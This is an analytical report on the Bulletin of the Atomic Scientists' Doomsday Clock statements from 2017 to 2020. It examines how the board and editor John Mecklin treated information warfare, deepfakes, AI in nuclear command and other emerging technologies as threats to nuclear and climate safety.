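# The Doomsday Clock and disruptive technologies, 2017 to 2020: the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under John Mecklin

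## The Doomsday Clock, the board that sets it and the editor who writes its statement

The Doomsday Clock symbolizes how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. Midnight represents the catastrophe, and the time left before midnight represents the remaining margin of safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago nonprofit that publishes a bimonthly magazine and a free website, has kept the Clock since 1947 and now announces its setting every January. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, explains its decision in an accompanying Clock statement and recommends action to governments. In the statements of 2017 to 2020, the board gave growing weight to cyber-enabled information warfare, the use of the internet and social media to deceive or divide a population for political or strategic ends. It also discussed artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology,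 hypersonic missiles and space weapons. The Bulletin's editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, wrote these statements for the board.

### Origin and settings

University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin in 1945. Two years later they turned their newsletter into a magazine and asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a physicist on the bomb project, to design the cover. According to CNN (2018), she first thought of using the letter U, for uranium, but chose a clock after listening to the scientists argue. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", a remark that Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* quotes from the Bulletin's list of questions and answers. The first setting was therefore an arbitrary design choice, and every later setting has been relative to it. The hand first moved in 1949,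 to three minutes to midnight, after the first Soviet nuclear test.

The timeline at the back of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), the Clock statement for that year, runs through all the changes. These are the ones that matter here:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance on the magazine's cover |
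| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | A "second nuclear age", and climate change |
| 2015, 2016 | 3 minutes | Nuclear modernization and unchecked climate change |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Reckless talk about nuclear weapons, disregard for expertise |
| 2018, 2019 | 2 minutes | Leaders' failure to deal with nuclear and climate danger |
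| 2020 | 100 seconds | Decay of the institutions that manage those dangers |

The hand moved 17 times in the 55 years from 1947 to 2002, and four times in the six years from 2015 to 2020. The steps also shrank, from two minutes in 2015 to 20 seconds in 2020. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained in a press release, *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020), that it had switched to seconds "to underscore the need for action". The board has never defined how much danger a second represents, so the smaller step in 2020 doesn't show that the world worsened less that year than in 2015.

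### How the board decides

For the Clock's first quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's co-founder and editor, alone decided where to set the hand. He talked with scientists inside and outside governments and explained his thinking in the magazine, according to an interview about the Clock that Sam Heydt (2022) published. Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president during the years this report covers, gave the usual account in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the Science and Security Board took over after Rabinowitch died in 1973.

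The board responsible for setting the Clock probably changed between 2007 and 2012. *5 minutes to midnight*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2007 Clock statement, attributes the move to the organization's Board of Directors. By 2012 the Science and Security Board was making the decision, according to an announcement on the website of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the Bulletin's funders. An editor's note in each statement from 2017 to 2020 assigns the decision to the Science and Security Board, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that included 13 Nobel laureates in 2020.

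The board meets in June and November, and the Bulletin announces the result in January. The 2020 statement includes biographies of nineteen board members. The chair, Robert Rosner, is an astrophysicist and a former director of Argonne National Laboratory. The other members included climate scientists such as Susan Solomon, arms control specialists such as Jon Wolfsthal, the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert, and Herb Lin, a specialist in cyber policy and information warfare. Several members worked on biological or military technology. None of the nineteen is described there as an AI researcher, though the board wrote about AI.

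The board sets the Clock without a formula, or at least without a published one. Its members do follow numbers, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in its answers to common questions, mentions counts of nuclear weapons and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. It adds that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool". Bronson told The Walrus that the time does not come from feeding data into computers. According to Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock*, members ask whether the world is more or less safe than it was a year earlier, and move the hand to match.

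The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) explains why the board left the Clock unchanged that year. The board weighed two diplomatic successes, the nuclear agreement with Iran and the Paris climate accord, against worsening relations between Washington and Moscow, the rebuilding of nuclear arsenals, and climate pledges too small to meet the Paris goal. It judged that the bad news had at least offset the good, but it assigned no scores or weights. It also repeated its 2015 view that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high", again without a figure. Critics have stressed that a reader could agree with every fact in the document and still have no way to derive three minutes rather than four.

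Rabinowitch had a stricter idea of what should move the hand. The directors quoted him in 2007 as saying that the Clock was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs" of international rivalry, and was meant to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger. A yearly announcement is a little hard to reconcile with that purpose. In a 2015 article for the University of Chicago, Jake J. Smith described how the board used to move the hand every few years with little press attention, until Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from the mid-2000s to 2015, set out to give the Clock more prominence. More than 2,000 media outlets covered her last announcement. Two years later, the Bulletin said in its press release *It is now two and a half minutes to midnight* that the board had acted partly on the words of one man, Donald Trump. The board could answer that an American president's words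 about nuclear weapons are themselves a large part of the danger, but acting on them still differs from what Rabinowitch described.

### Whose words are they?

Before joining the Bulletin, Mecklin was an investigative reporter at the *Houston Post*, covered the Persian Gulf War from Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and edited several publications, including *High Country News* and *Miller-McCune*, a magazine about research and public policy. The Bulletin announced in December 2013 that he would succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as editor. He was still editor in January 2026, when his name appeared on the title page of the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

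The title pages from 2017 to 2020 all list "Editor, John Mecklin" beneath the name of the board. They don't explain what he did as editor, but Bronson described some of his work in her forewords. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), she thanked him for helping to blend "differences in viewpoints and multiple voices into a unified statement", which she said was "no easy feat". A year later she called him "the writer of this report" and credited him with finding the strongest expression of the ideas that board members had discussed.

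Together, her two remarks describe a writer who drafts on behalf of a committee. The layout of the documents fits that description. The 2020 statement places Mecklin's biography after those of the board members, under its own heading. *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues), a reprint of the 2015 statement, lists fifteen board members in its byline but not Mecklin, who had by then been editor for about a year.

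Bronson wrote the forewords to thank people and had no reason to record who proposed or objected to each phrase, but they are enough to settle how to read the two kinds of text. A Clock statement is good evidence of what the board agreed to publish but not of what any one person believed, including Mecklin, because a text that blends differing views tends to hide the differences. For example, if one member thought AI the gravest danger of the century and another thought it mostly hype, both could have signed a sentence calling it a concern. An editorial under Mecklin's own name is evidence of his opinion and doesn't commit anyone on the board to it. If the same idea appears in both, he may have brought it to the board or picked it up there, and the published record alone doesn't show which.

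### New technologies before 2017

The Bulletin was interested in dangers other than the bomb long before Mecklin became editor. Its founders expected the bomb to be only the first of many dangerous inventions. But the Clock itself focused mainly on nuclear weapons for sixty years, until the Bulletin broadened its scope in 2007.

Bronson, writing for the Kroc Institute (2023), explained that in 2007 the directors had to choose whether the Clock would measure how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation or how close it was to destroying itself with technologies of its own making. There was no need to choose in 1947, because only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity then. The directors chose the broader measure. They considered nanotechnology and bioterrorism, according to BioEd Online's *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*, and in the end added climate change, whose dangers they called "nearly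 as dire as those posed by nuclear weapons".

Bronson counts this among the most controversial decisions the organization has made, since climate change works over decades and a nuclear exchange could be over in minutes. She defends it by saying that a single measure lets people ask whether humanity is at greater risk now than before. That is a fair reason for having one dial, but it means the settings of two minutes to midnight in 1953 and 2018 measure somewhat different risks.

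Neither AI nor synthetic biology appears in the 2007 statement. The directors wrote about newer technology only in connection with nuclear weapons. They worried that rapid communications and trade in dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) would help more countries build a bomb. They also worried about nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and machines through which governments order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. These systems depended on complex electronics, and the directors cited false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995.

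Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society and one of the Bulletin's sponsors, gave the broader warning in the press release that accompanied the statement, which survives as *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007). He said that "emerging technologies in the life sciences" could also end civilization. The Bulletin's standard description of the Clock that year, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York reproduced, contained the same phrase. The official description thus included biology before the directors had made the case for this in a statement. By 2015 it had widened to "new technologies emerging in other domains".

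In January 2014, a month after the Bulletin named Mecklin as its next editor, the board kept the Clock at five minutes to midnight because the risk of "civilization-threatening technological catastrophe" remained high, according to *Top scientists ask UN leaders to act on nuclear weapons, climate change* (2014). The board's closing line that year was "We can manage our technology, or become victims of it."

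The 2015 statement has a section on emerging technological threats. It begins with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where, in the board's view, doctors knew what to do but institutions responded too slowly. From there Eden and colleagues argue that synthetic biology and the possibility of bioterrorism call for governments to act faster. They also warn that cyberattacks might destabilize governments and banks. In its one, cautious sentence on AI, the board reports other people's worry, noting that advances in the field had led "a number of prominent individuals to express concern" about human command and control over the coming decades.

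In 2016 the board wrote in its own voice that it was "clear" that biotechnology, AI "particularly for use in robotic weapons", and cyber developments "all have the potential to create global-scale risk". The claim was firmer than the year before, but the section was shorter, at only two paragraphs. In both years the board complained that dual-use science was advancing faster than society's ability to control it. It asked for new institutions to deal with possible catastrophic misuse, but listed this demand last, after those on nuclear weapons, climate change and nuclear waste. It did not cite new technology as a reason for the Clock's setting in either year.

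Before 2017, AI was low on the board's list and disinformation was not on it at all. When board members wrote about cyber dangers in their 2015 statement, they meant hacking. Neither that statement nor the next contains a warning about online propaganda or the corruption of public debate.

### "Existential threat" and "threat multiplier"

In 2016 the board reserved the word "existential" for nuclear weapons and climate change, and explained what it meant: "They threaten the very existence of civilization". A war that left scattered survivors but no functioning states would therefore count, even though humans would not be extinct. In the Bulletin's usage, then, an existential threat is one that could end civilization or the human species.

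A threat multiplier makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe on its own. In 2020, the board called cyber-enabled information warfare a threat multiplier because it "undercuts society's ability to respond".

A forged recording in which a president appears to order a missile strike could lead a nuclear-armed rival to fire first if the rival heard it during a crisis and believed it. The forgery destroys nothing itself, but it multiplies the existential threat from nuclear weapons by making their use more likely. In a world without nuclear weapons, the same recording might cause a riot or a border clash.

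A danger can multiply other threats and also be a threat in its own right. Calling it a multiplier describes how it does harm but leaves open how much harm it could do alone. In 2007, the directors wrote that climate change itself threatened civilization, and that it would probably contribute to mass migration and perhaps to wars over land and water.

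## The board's position: information warfare worsens nuclear and climate danger

The board set out much of its argument in 2017, three years before it called information warfare a threat multiplier. In that year's Clock statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), board members wrote that democracies need informed voters to decide policy, including on nuclear weapons and climate change. They feared that hacking and fake news had corrupted what American voters knew in 2016. Over the next three years the board filled in the reasoning, but the bigger change was that it gave the argument more prominence.

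### Four statements compared

| Year | Heading of the technology section | Place of online deception in the argument | Remedy proposed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Potential threats from emerging technologies | One of several reasons for moving the hand | New institutions to deal with misuse of technology |
| 2018 | Emerging technologies and global risk | One paragraph of the introduction, after nuclear weapons and climate | Protocols to penalize misuse of information technology |
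| 2019 | The threat of information warfare and other disruptive technologies | Opening paragraph, as something that worsens both existential threats | International talks on norms against such misuse |
| 2020 | The increased threat of information warfare and other disruptive technologies | Opening sentence, as a "threat multiplier" | Talks on norms against misuse of science, and "focused attention" to information technology |

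In 2017 the board gave Russian interference in the US election as one reason for moving the hand. It wrote that one person's remarks had not historically influenced the setting, but that falling public confidence in democratic institutions did. It said that hacking and deception, apparently directed by Moscow, had put both American democracy and Russian intentions in doubt, "and thereby made the world more dangerous". The board also discussed Donald Trump's remarks at length. It moved the hand by less than a minute, for the first time, because he had been president for only a few days. The technology section also covered autonomous machines, gene editing and attacks on power grids, and the board described the potentially existential threats from such technologies as "limited at the current time".

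Nuclear danger dominated the next statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018). North Korea had tested what experts took to be a true thermonuclear device and a missile with a range of more than 8,000 kilometers, while Trump and Kim Jong-un traded threats. Bronson wrote in her foreword that the nuclear landscape "takes center stage". The board gave online deception much less attention, but its concern now extended beyond elections. It described a loss of public trust in politics, the media and science, "and in facts themselves", and complained that Facebook and Google had been slow to protect people from manipulation.

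In 2018, the board wrote that the nuclear, climate and technological dangers would have justified moving the hand by themselves, "but there has also been a breakdown in the international order". It said the United States had made this breakdown worse by stepping back from its leading role. The breakdown would become a more important reason in 2020.

The term "information warfare" first appeared in the board's argument in the Bulletin's 2019 statement, in both the opening paragraph and the heading of the technology section. According to the board, the growing use of information warfare had "exacerbated" the nuclear and climate threats during 2018. The board still kept the Clock at two minutes to midnight, but warned against taking the unchanged setting for stability, because the world had now spent two years in a "new abnormal" as worrying as the worst periods of the Cold War. It also welcomed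 the calmer tone between Washington and Pyongyang, which may have offset the new danger in its deliberations, though it didn't say so.

The board used the phrase "threat multiplier" once in its 2020 statement, in the first sentence. Elsewhere it wrote that propaganda "amplified" or had "heightened" the threats of nuclear war and climate change, similar to its 2019 wording. The label made it easier to state the board's position that information warfare worsened these two existential dangers. Herb Lin, a member of the board, went further in an article under his own name, calling information warfare an existential threat in its own right.

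### How deception is supposed to multiply the danger

The board explained the mechanism most fully in its 2019 statement. It conceded that countries have long used propaganda and lies, but saw a new danger in social media, which let propagandists reach large populations in other countries cheaply and more or less anonymously while tailoring messages to narrow groups. The board argued that "a quantitative change of sufficient magnitude qualifies as a qualitative change".

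Information warfare works by playing on prejudices that people already hold. As its messages spread, people stop agreeing on basic facts and judge a claim by how many others believe it. The board contrasted this attack on trust with a "cyber Armageddon" of blackouts and financial collapse. If a hacker shuts down a power station, engineers can repair the damaged equipment.

Institutions weaken next, because government, journalism and education depend on a public that believes at least some of what they report. The board thought that national leaders were deliberately destroying this trust by lying and by dismissing accurate reports as fake news. Much of what it called information warfare was therefore domestic. Its 2019 list of those responsible included "countries, leaders and subnational groups of many stripes", so a president who misleads his own citizens about the climate counts, as does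 a foreign intelligence service.

The last step is the failure to deal with the two existential threats. For climate change, the reasoning is that people who doubt the science don't press their governments to cut emissions, and that governments don't cut them without pressure. The same slow process could hinder arms control, since a treaty needs political support and some agreement about what the other side is doing. But a forged missile order, or any other false report that a leader believed in a crisis, could start a nuclear war much faster, without public trust collapsing first.

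The slow process is hard to separate from everything else that delays climate policy. By the board's account, global carbon dioxide emissions rose exponentially until 2012, levelled off from 2013 to 2016 and then began to rise again. Social media was spreading throughout the plateau. The board claimed only that deception aggravates the problem, and the plateau doesn't refute that claim, but emissions figures alone can't show how large the effect is. The faster process is easier to examine because it produces particular incidents, one of which Bronson cited in her foreword to the 2017 statement.

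### A nuclear threat over a fabricated story

In December 2016 the website AWD News published a false story under a headline in which Israel's defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops into Syria. The story was also careless. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the first paragraph contradicted the headline by attributing the threat to a former defense minister, Moshe Ya'alon.

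Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defense minister, believed the report and wrote on Twitter on December 23 that Israel was threatening nuclear retaliation over Pakistan's presumed role in Syria. He added, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." CBS News' *Fake news sets off Twitter confrontation between Pakistan and Israel* noted that Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defense ministry replied on Twitter that Ya'alon had never made the statement and that the reports were "entirely false". Hundreds of users had shared Asif's message, according to Dawn.

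Bronson told the story to show that "words matter and fake news is dangerous". She said Pakistan's foreign minister wrote the tweet, but CBS News and Dawn both identify the writer as the defense minister. The rest of her account is accurate. If anything, the correction helps her case, because a defense minister's words about nuclear weapons carry more military weight.

The incident confirms part of the mechanism, since it shows that a crude fabrication on an obscure website could lead a senior official in a nuclear-armed state to make a public nuclear threat. NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, uses it as an example of how false information can fool national decision makers as well as the public. But nothing in these accounts suggests that either country changed the readiness of its forces. The two governments were not in a military confrontation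 at the time, and a denial was enough to end the matter. Pakistani officials criticized Asif afterwards, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, and a diplomat faulted him for consulting no one before he tweeted. The ordinary checks therefore worked in this case, though late. It also isn't clear that the people behind AWD News had any strategic aim, so the episode may have been an accidental result of fake news rather than information warfare.

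It is unclear what would have happened if Asif's tweet had appeared during, say, an armed clash between India and Pakistan. In *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, Kumleben and Woolley (2020) begin with the tweet, then consider how false information might mislead governments and citizens in a crisis. One of their examples is the false missile alert that Hawaii's emergency agency sent to residents' phones on January 13, 2018. Officials took 38 minutes to retract it fully, and the governor took 15 minutes to get into his Twitter account. That alert was a mistake, but a hostile state could imitate it and follow it with a flood of alarming posts from automated accounts.

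According to a former communications director of Britain's Labour Party, party officials spent about £5,000 during the 2017 election campaign on online advertisements aimed at their own leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and his close aides. They wanted him to think the campaign was using the messages he preferred. Kumleben and Woolley, who cite this example, argue that a foreign government could do the same to a leader who distrusts his intelligence briefings and believes social media reflects public opinion.

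Both scenarios are extrapolations, one from an error and the other from a party intrigue. The chapter also makes only a modest claim about war, that propaganda attacks will bring countries "unnecessarily closer" to open hostilities rather than push them into fighting. This is nearly the same idea as a threat multiplier, and the Pakistani incident supports it about as much as a single harmless case can.

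### Why the hand moved 20 seconds

The board's 2020 setting put the world nearer to doomsday than it had been during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands more nuclear weapons than the United States and Russia had in 2020. The board admitted that this claim "demands serious explanation".

The board's explanation, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019* reproduces in full, has two parts. The board first judged that "the complex technological threats the world faces" were "at least as dangerous" as in the previous two years. These threats seem to include nuclear weapons and climate change as well as the newer technologies, and "at least as dangerous" allows for no increase in danger. If the board had stopped there, it could have left the hand at two minutes, as it did in 2019.

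Then came the reason for moving it. The means by which leaders had previously managed these dangers were "themselves being dismantled or undermined", and nobody was making a realistic effort to replace them. The board had several examples:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a whole class of American and Russian missiles, ended in 2019.
- Washington was suggesting that it would not extend New START, the agreement that limits the two countries' deployed long-range nuclear weapons.
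- The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, and Iran was enriching more uranium in response.
- The United States had also formalized its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

A car that travels no faster than it did last year is still more likely to crash if its owner has since removed the brakes. By the same reasoning, the board could consistently hold both that the threats themselves were roughly as bad as before and that the world was closer to catastrophe.

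The board treated information warfare as a contributing cause. It wrote that institutions had failed to deal with the two threats "for a variety of reasons that include a corrupted and manipulated media environment". It did not attribute the end of any particular agreement to online deception, and its account of the missile treaty gave other causes. In 2018 it had described mutual accusations of cheating and a new Russian cruise missile, and in 2019 an American decision to withdraw. A better-informed public might have punished leaders for abandoning arms control, but the board didn't try to show this.

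The board was also not entirely consistent about how information warfare relates to the nuclear and climate dangers. In the opening sentence of its statement, it described information warfare as compounding those dangers. Near the end, it listed information warfare beside them as a third threat and described the decline of institutions as compounding all three.

The Bulletin's 2020 press release simplified the board's position. Its headline presented the rise of "Cyber-Enabled Disinformation Campaigns" as one of three causes of the move, alongside the nuclear threat and climate inaction, and its text called these the "three worsening factors". This list left out the board's main argument, which was about the loss of safeguards. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock closer than ever before to apocalypse* gave that argument more weight by opening with the dismantling of arms control.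 AFP's *'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2020) likewise put nuclear weapons and climate change first and treated information warfare as compounding them.

In 2020 the board gave the Clock's setting as 100 seconds rather than "one minute and 40 seconds", although it had written "two and a half minutes" in 2017. Bronson explained the choice in her foreword to the 2020 statement by comparing it to American football, in which play stops when two minutes remain in each half and teams then change how they make decisions. She wrote that the world had entered a similar period, with high danger and little margin for error. The board's argument does not establish two minutes as a real threshold of that kind; it was just the closest the Clock had previously been to midnight. The switch to seconds does not seem to have hurt publicity, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted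 7,580 news stories in the first two weeks.

### Deepfakes, biology, hypersonic missiles and space weapons

In 2020, deepfakes were the only new technology that the board treated as part of information warfare itself. It described them as audio and video recordings that are "essentially undetectable as false" and warned of two harms. A fake recording could cause a misunderstanding or provocation that leads to war, and a stream of fakes could leave the public too confused to act on serious problems. The first is the fast version of the multiplier mechanism and the second is the slow one. The board presented both harms as possibilities and gave no example of a deepfake that had already caused either.

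In a separate sentence, the board listed three other fields as "further opportunities for disruption". In biology, it warned that genetic engineering tools were becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies were also collecting people's genetic information for health care and profit, and the board worried that someone could use it to design more effective biological weapons. Countries still disagreed about how to verify compliance with the treaty banning such weapons. The year before, the board's main biological example had been the editing of human genomes in China.

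Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The board objected that a country under attack would have very little time to respond and might not know whether the approaching missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its government could assume the warhead was nuclear and escalate. According to AFP, Russia had announced a new hypersonic glide missile by then, and the United States was testing its own.

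The board noted that several countries were testing or deploying anti-satellite weapons, including projectiles, lasers and radio-frequency devices, and that the United States had created a Space Force. It did not explain how these developments might lead to war. The same part of the statement included a paragraph on artificial intelligence, mostly about weapons and military command.

The board did not call any of these technologies a threat multiplier, though hypersonic missiles seem to be one in the ordinary sense, because they make nuclear war more likely. So does the sabotage of computer networks, which the board had warned in 2019 could provoke a nuclear response. The most likely explanation is that the board reserved the label for damage to society's general ability to respond. Widespread deception could impair almost any collective decision, including decisions about emissions, epidemics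 and the missiles themselves, whereas a hypersonic missile shortens the time for one decision in one kind of crisis. But the board never stated this distinction, and it also wrote that threats to public information were especially dangerous when "coupled with" the newer technologies.

### Remedies that grew weaker

The board's proposals for dealing with information warfare became less demanding even as its description of the threat became more alarming. In the 2018 statement it asked governments to establish protocols that would "discourage and penalize" the misuse of information technology to destroy public trust. In 2019 it asked them to begin discussing norms for the same purpose. In 2020 it wanted those discussions to cover "the misuse of science" instead, and asked only for "focused attention" to information technology. The 2017 and 2018 lists of recommendations ended with a call for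 new international institutions to handle dangerous technologies, which the 2019 and 2020 lists omitted. The 2020 list did include American-Russian talks on cyberwarfare, hypersonic technology and weapons in space, but no comparable step on biology.

The board may have concluded that binding rules were out of reach. Such rules would be awkward to write, partly because the national leaders who would have to negotiate the penalties were, in the board's view, some of the worst offenders. A rule against undermining trust in political institutions could also help a government silence its critics, and the board did not discuss how to prevent that.

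The board put more hope in citizens. In all three statements from 2018 to 2020, it told them that they could "insist on facts, and discount nonsense", and in 2020 it added that they had the power to expose disinformation on social media. This advice is hard to reconcile with the board's argument that many of these citizens can no longer tell what is true. Still, some people are harder to deceive than others, and there might be enough of them to put pressure on governments. The board criticized Facebook and Google by name in 2018 but asked nothing of either company in the next two statements.

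## AI in the Clock statements and in Mecklin's own editorials

The board never gave AI much more than a paragraph in its Clock statements from 2017 to 2020, but its concerns moved from a vague worry about the coming decades to specific worries about weapons and military command. Mecklin's own editorials were broader. In 2018 he argued that new technologies create new kinds of danger when they combine, a different argument from the board's about information warfare.

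### From self-driving cars to nuclear command

In the Bulletin's 2017 statement, the board mentioned self-driving cars as a benefit of "autonomous machine systems", then warned that without good governance the risks from such systems "could emerge in coming decades as existential". Its only example of a risk was weapons that decide to kill without human input, and it didn't explain how an autonomous machine might end civilization. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only in Bronson's foreword, where she wrote that future innovation in biology, AI and the cyber realm might pose challenges similar to those of nuclear weapons and climate change. In the next three statements, the board made no claim about AI stronger than its 2017 warning.

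AI takes up even less of the Bulletin's 2018 statement. The board wrote that the hacking of connected devices, the misuse of synthetic biology, and weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision "already pose potential global security risks". It now treated the danger as present but described it in milder terms. It also repeated its general warning from 2017 about potentially existential threats from emerging technologies.

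A year later, in the Bulletin's 2019 statement, the board complained that AI was advancing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace". Autonomous weapons were still its main concern, but it also expected AI to have growing economic and social effects. It wanted countries to develop a cooperative system to secure the benefits and limit the harm, but gave no details of how it might work.

By 2020 the pace had become "frenzied", and the board raised a new worry in the Bulletin's statement that year, that armed forces were now using AI in command and control. The board warned that hackers could manipulate these systems and that AI had "known shortcomings", so it called it crucial that nuclear command and control "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers". This was the board's most specific demand about AI in the four years, though it named no country or system that had prompted it.

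The board did not discuss an AI system that pursues its own goals in any of the four statements. In each case, people cause the harm by building the weapons, hacking the computers or failing to regulate. The 2017 sentence about autonomous machines is broad enough to include a system that escapes human control, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests that the board had this in mind. In 2020 the board wrote of "marginally controlled AI development", which seems to refer to weak oversight of the people developing AI.

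Only the 2018 list of recommended actions contains anything on AI. The board ended that list with a call for new institutions, in which it singled out autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. Its 2017 version of the call named no technology. It is odd that the 2020 list omits AI, because the board proposed American-Russian talks there on several other military technologies. A mutual promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would have fitted easily among those proposals.

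### A divided board and a doubtful editor

Some of the board's caution probably came from disagreement among its members. London Bubble, a London theater company, interviewed Mecklin on September 1, 2015, for a project about Hiroshima. In the transcript, *After Hiroshima Research interview* (2015), he says the Bulletin covers nuclear power, climate change, emerging military technologies and biosecurity, including synthetic biology. He doesn't mention AI by name, though he may have counted it among the military technologies.

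AI came up only after an hour, when the interviewer passed on someone else's question. Mecklin replied that the board "is split on this issue" and had not formally decided whether AI was an existential threat. Some members took the recent warnings from prominent people seriously, and others didn't.

When pressed for his own view, Mecklin named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine far more capable than humans might drive them extinct in pursuing its goals. Mecklin was slightly inclined to think the threat less significant and less immediate than Bostrom did. "I'm not a true believer in that crap, as yet," he told London Bubble. But he refused to say Bostrom was wrong, and he thought the subject needed a lot of study.

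These were unprepared remarks, and Mecklin would surely have worded them differently in print. They are still the best evidence that the board could disagree about AI while issuing a unified Clock statement. Four months later, in its 2016 statement, the board called AI a potential global risk but not an existential one, which both camps could accept. The board's membership changed in the following years, so the 2015 split may not explain every later sentence. But the disagreement continued, and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board still described existential risk from AI as "highly contested".

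### Pandora's box

Mecklin argued for the Bulletin's wide scope in *The new threat matrix*, his introduction to a 2018 issue of the magazine. He quoted Rabinowitch, who called the atom bomb the earliest of many "dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin ended by writing that nobody can ever close the box, so people must keep watching what comes out of it.

Bronson drew on the remark in her forewords of 2017 and 2020, and Mecklin used it in November 2019, when he wrote that Rabinowitch had made it "very early on". Neither named the article it came from. Rabinowitch's sentence begins "It was anticipated", which sounds more like a founder looking back than a forecast from 1945, and the one article by him that Mecklin cited in 2018 is a retrospective from 1970. The remark shows how Rabinowitch understood the magazine's purpose, but it is weaker evidence of what the founders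 foresaw. It also gives the Bulletin a reason to watch new technologies in general, but it doesn't show that AI in particular is dangerous.

Mecklin worried about AI because, he wrote, fast-changing technologies increasingly intersect and pose new types of global threats as they do. He asked whether rising seas and long droughts might destabilize countries that have nuclear weapons, whether a government could use gene editing and brain-computer interfaces to create "superwarriors", and whether AI and gene editing would produce crops that can withstand climate change or a disaster that nobody intended. He called these possibilities expert assessments rather than science fiction, and thought some of the threats were likely, but didn't say which.

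### How AI and cyberweapons could upset the nuclear balance

Mecklin asked whether some combination of AI and cyberweapons might undermine the nuclear balance that has held since the Second World War. He didn't develop the question, but Pavel Sharikov, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, did in the Bulletin the same year.

The nuclear balance depends on information. The United States and Russia each hold back from attacking because the other would detect or survive the attack and retaliate. Each government therefore has to trust its own warning and command systems, which run on computers.

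A cyberweapon could exploit that trust. Sharikov (2018), in *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons*, conceded that there was no evidence that hackers could attack nuclear military facilities, but pointed out that they might not need to take control of any weapon, because they could do enough damage by deceiving the computers or sending false signals. In a shorter version of the argument, the EastWest Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*, he reasoned that nuclear command systems are vulnerable because they are digital. He inferred this from how computers work in general and gave no example of a successful attack.

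Sharikov described two ways AI would help an attacker. Programs could store what they find while scouting a network and use it to plan a way in, and swarms of programs could cooperate without a central controller. Both kinds could find weaknesses faster than human hackers and time attacks to do the most damage.

If the defending government also relied on AI to interpret warnings, a false signal might get further before anyone questioned it. Sharikov worried most about military AI's role in decisions, because it might escalate in a crisis when time was short.

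The last step is a launch, by Russia or the United States, in response to an attack that isn't happening. Sharikov thought that neither government would want to provoke this but that a third party, such as a terrorist group, might. Cyberattacks are also hard to trace, so the victim could easily blame the wrong country.

False alarms have happened without hackers or AI. In 2015 Mecklin told London Bubble about one in 1995, when a Norwegian rocket launch looked to Russian analysts like the start of an American attack. By his account, Boris Yeltsin's advisers were almost unanimous in urging him to launch, and only his refusal prevented a nuclear war. Mecklin told the story to show that the world had relied on luck. The story also supports the board's later demand for human control, because Yeltsin was able to doubt what his systems and advisers told him. But a leader can also believe a false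 warning and order a launch, so human control removes only part of the danger.

AI might also weaken deterrence without any hacking. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarizes a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The paper describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and presents a greater concern, that AI would encourage humans to take potentially apocalyptic risks. An article from the Bulletin suggests how this could happen. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a government might doubt that its own would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to use them early in a crisis.

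### Intersection and multiplication

The board argued that deception through information warfare weakens a whole society's ability to deal with existing dangers. Mecklin argued that two technologies can intersect to produce a danger that neither would produce as easily alone. Deceiving a few machines and officers would be enough to cause it, even if the public believed nothing false.

The remedies differ as well. Better journalism might help voters resist propaganda, but it would not make an early-warning system safer. Sharikov wanted Russia and the United States to declare that they would not attack each other's nuclear command systems with cyber or AI technologies. He also suggested limits on these technologies modeled on the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, in which both countries agreed to remain vulnerable rather than race to build defenses. He admitted that verifying limits on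 AI would be nearly impossible.

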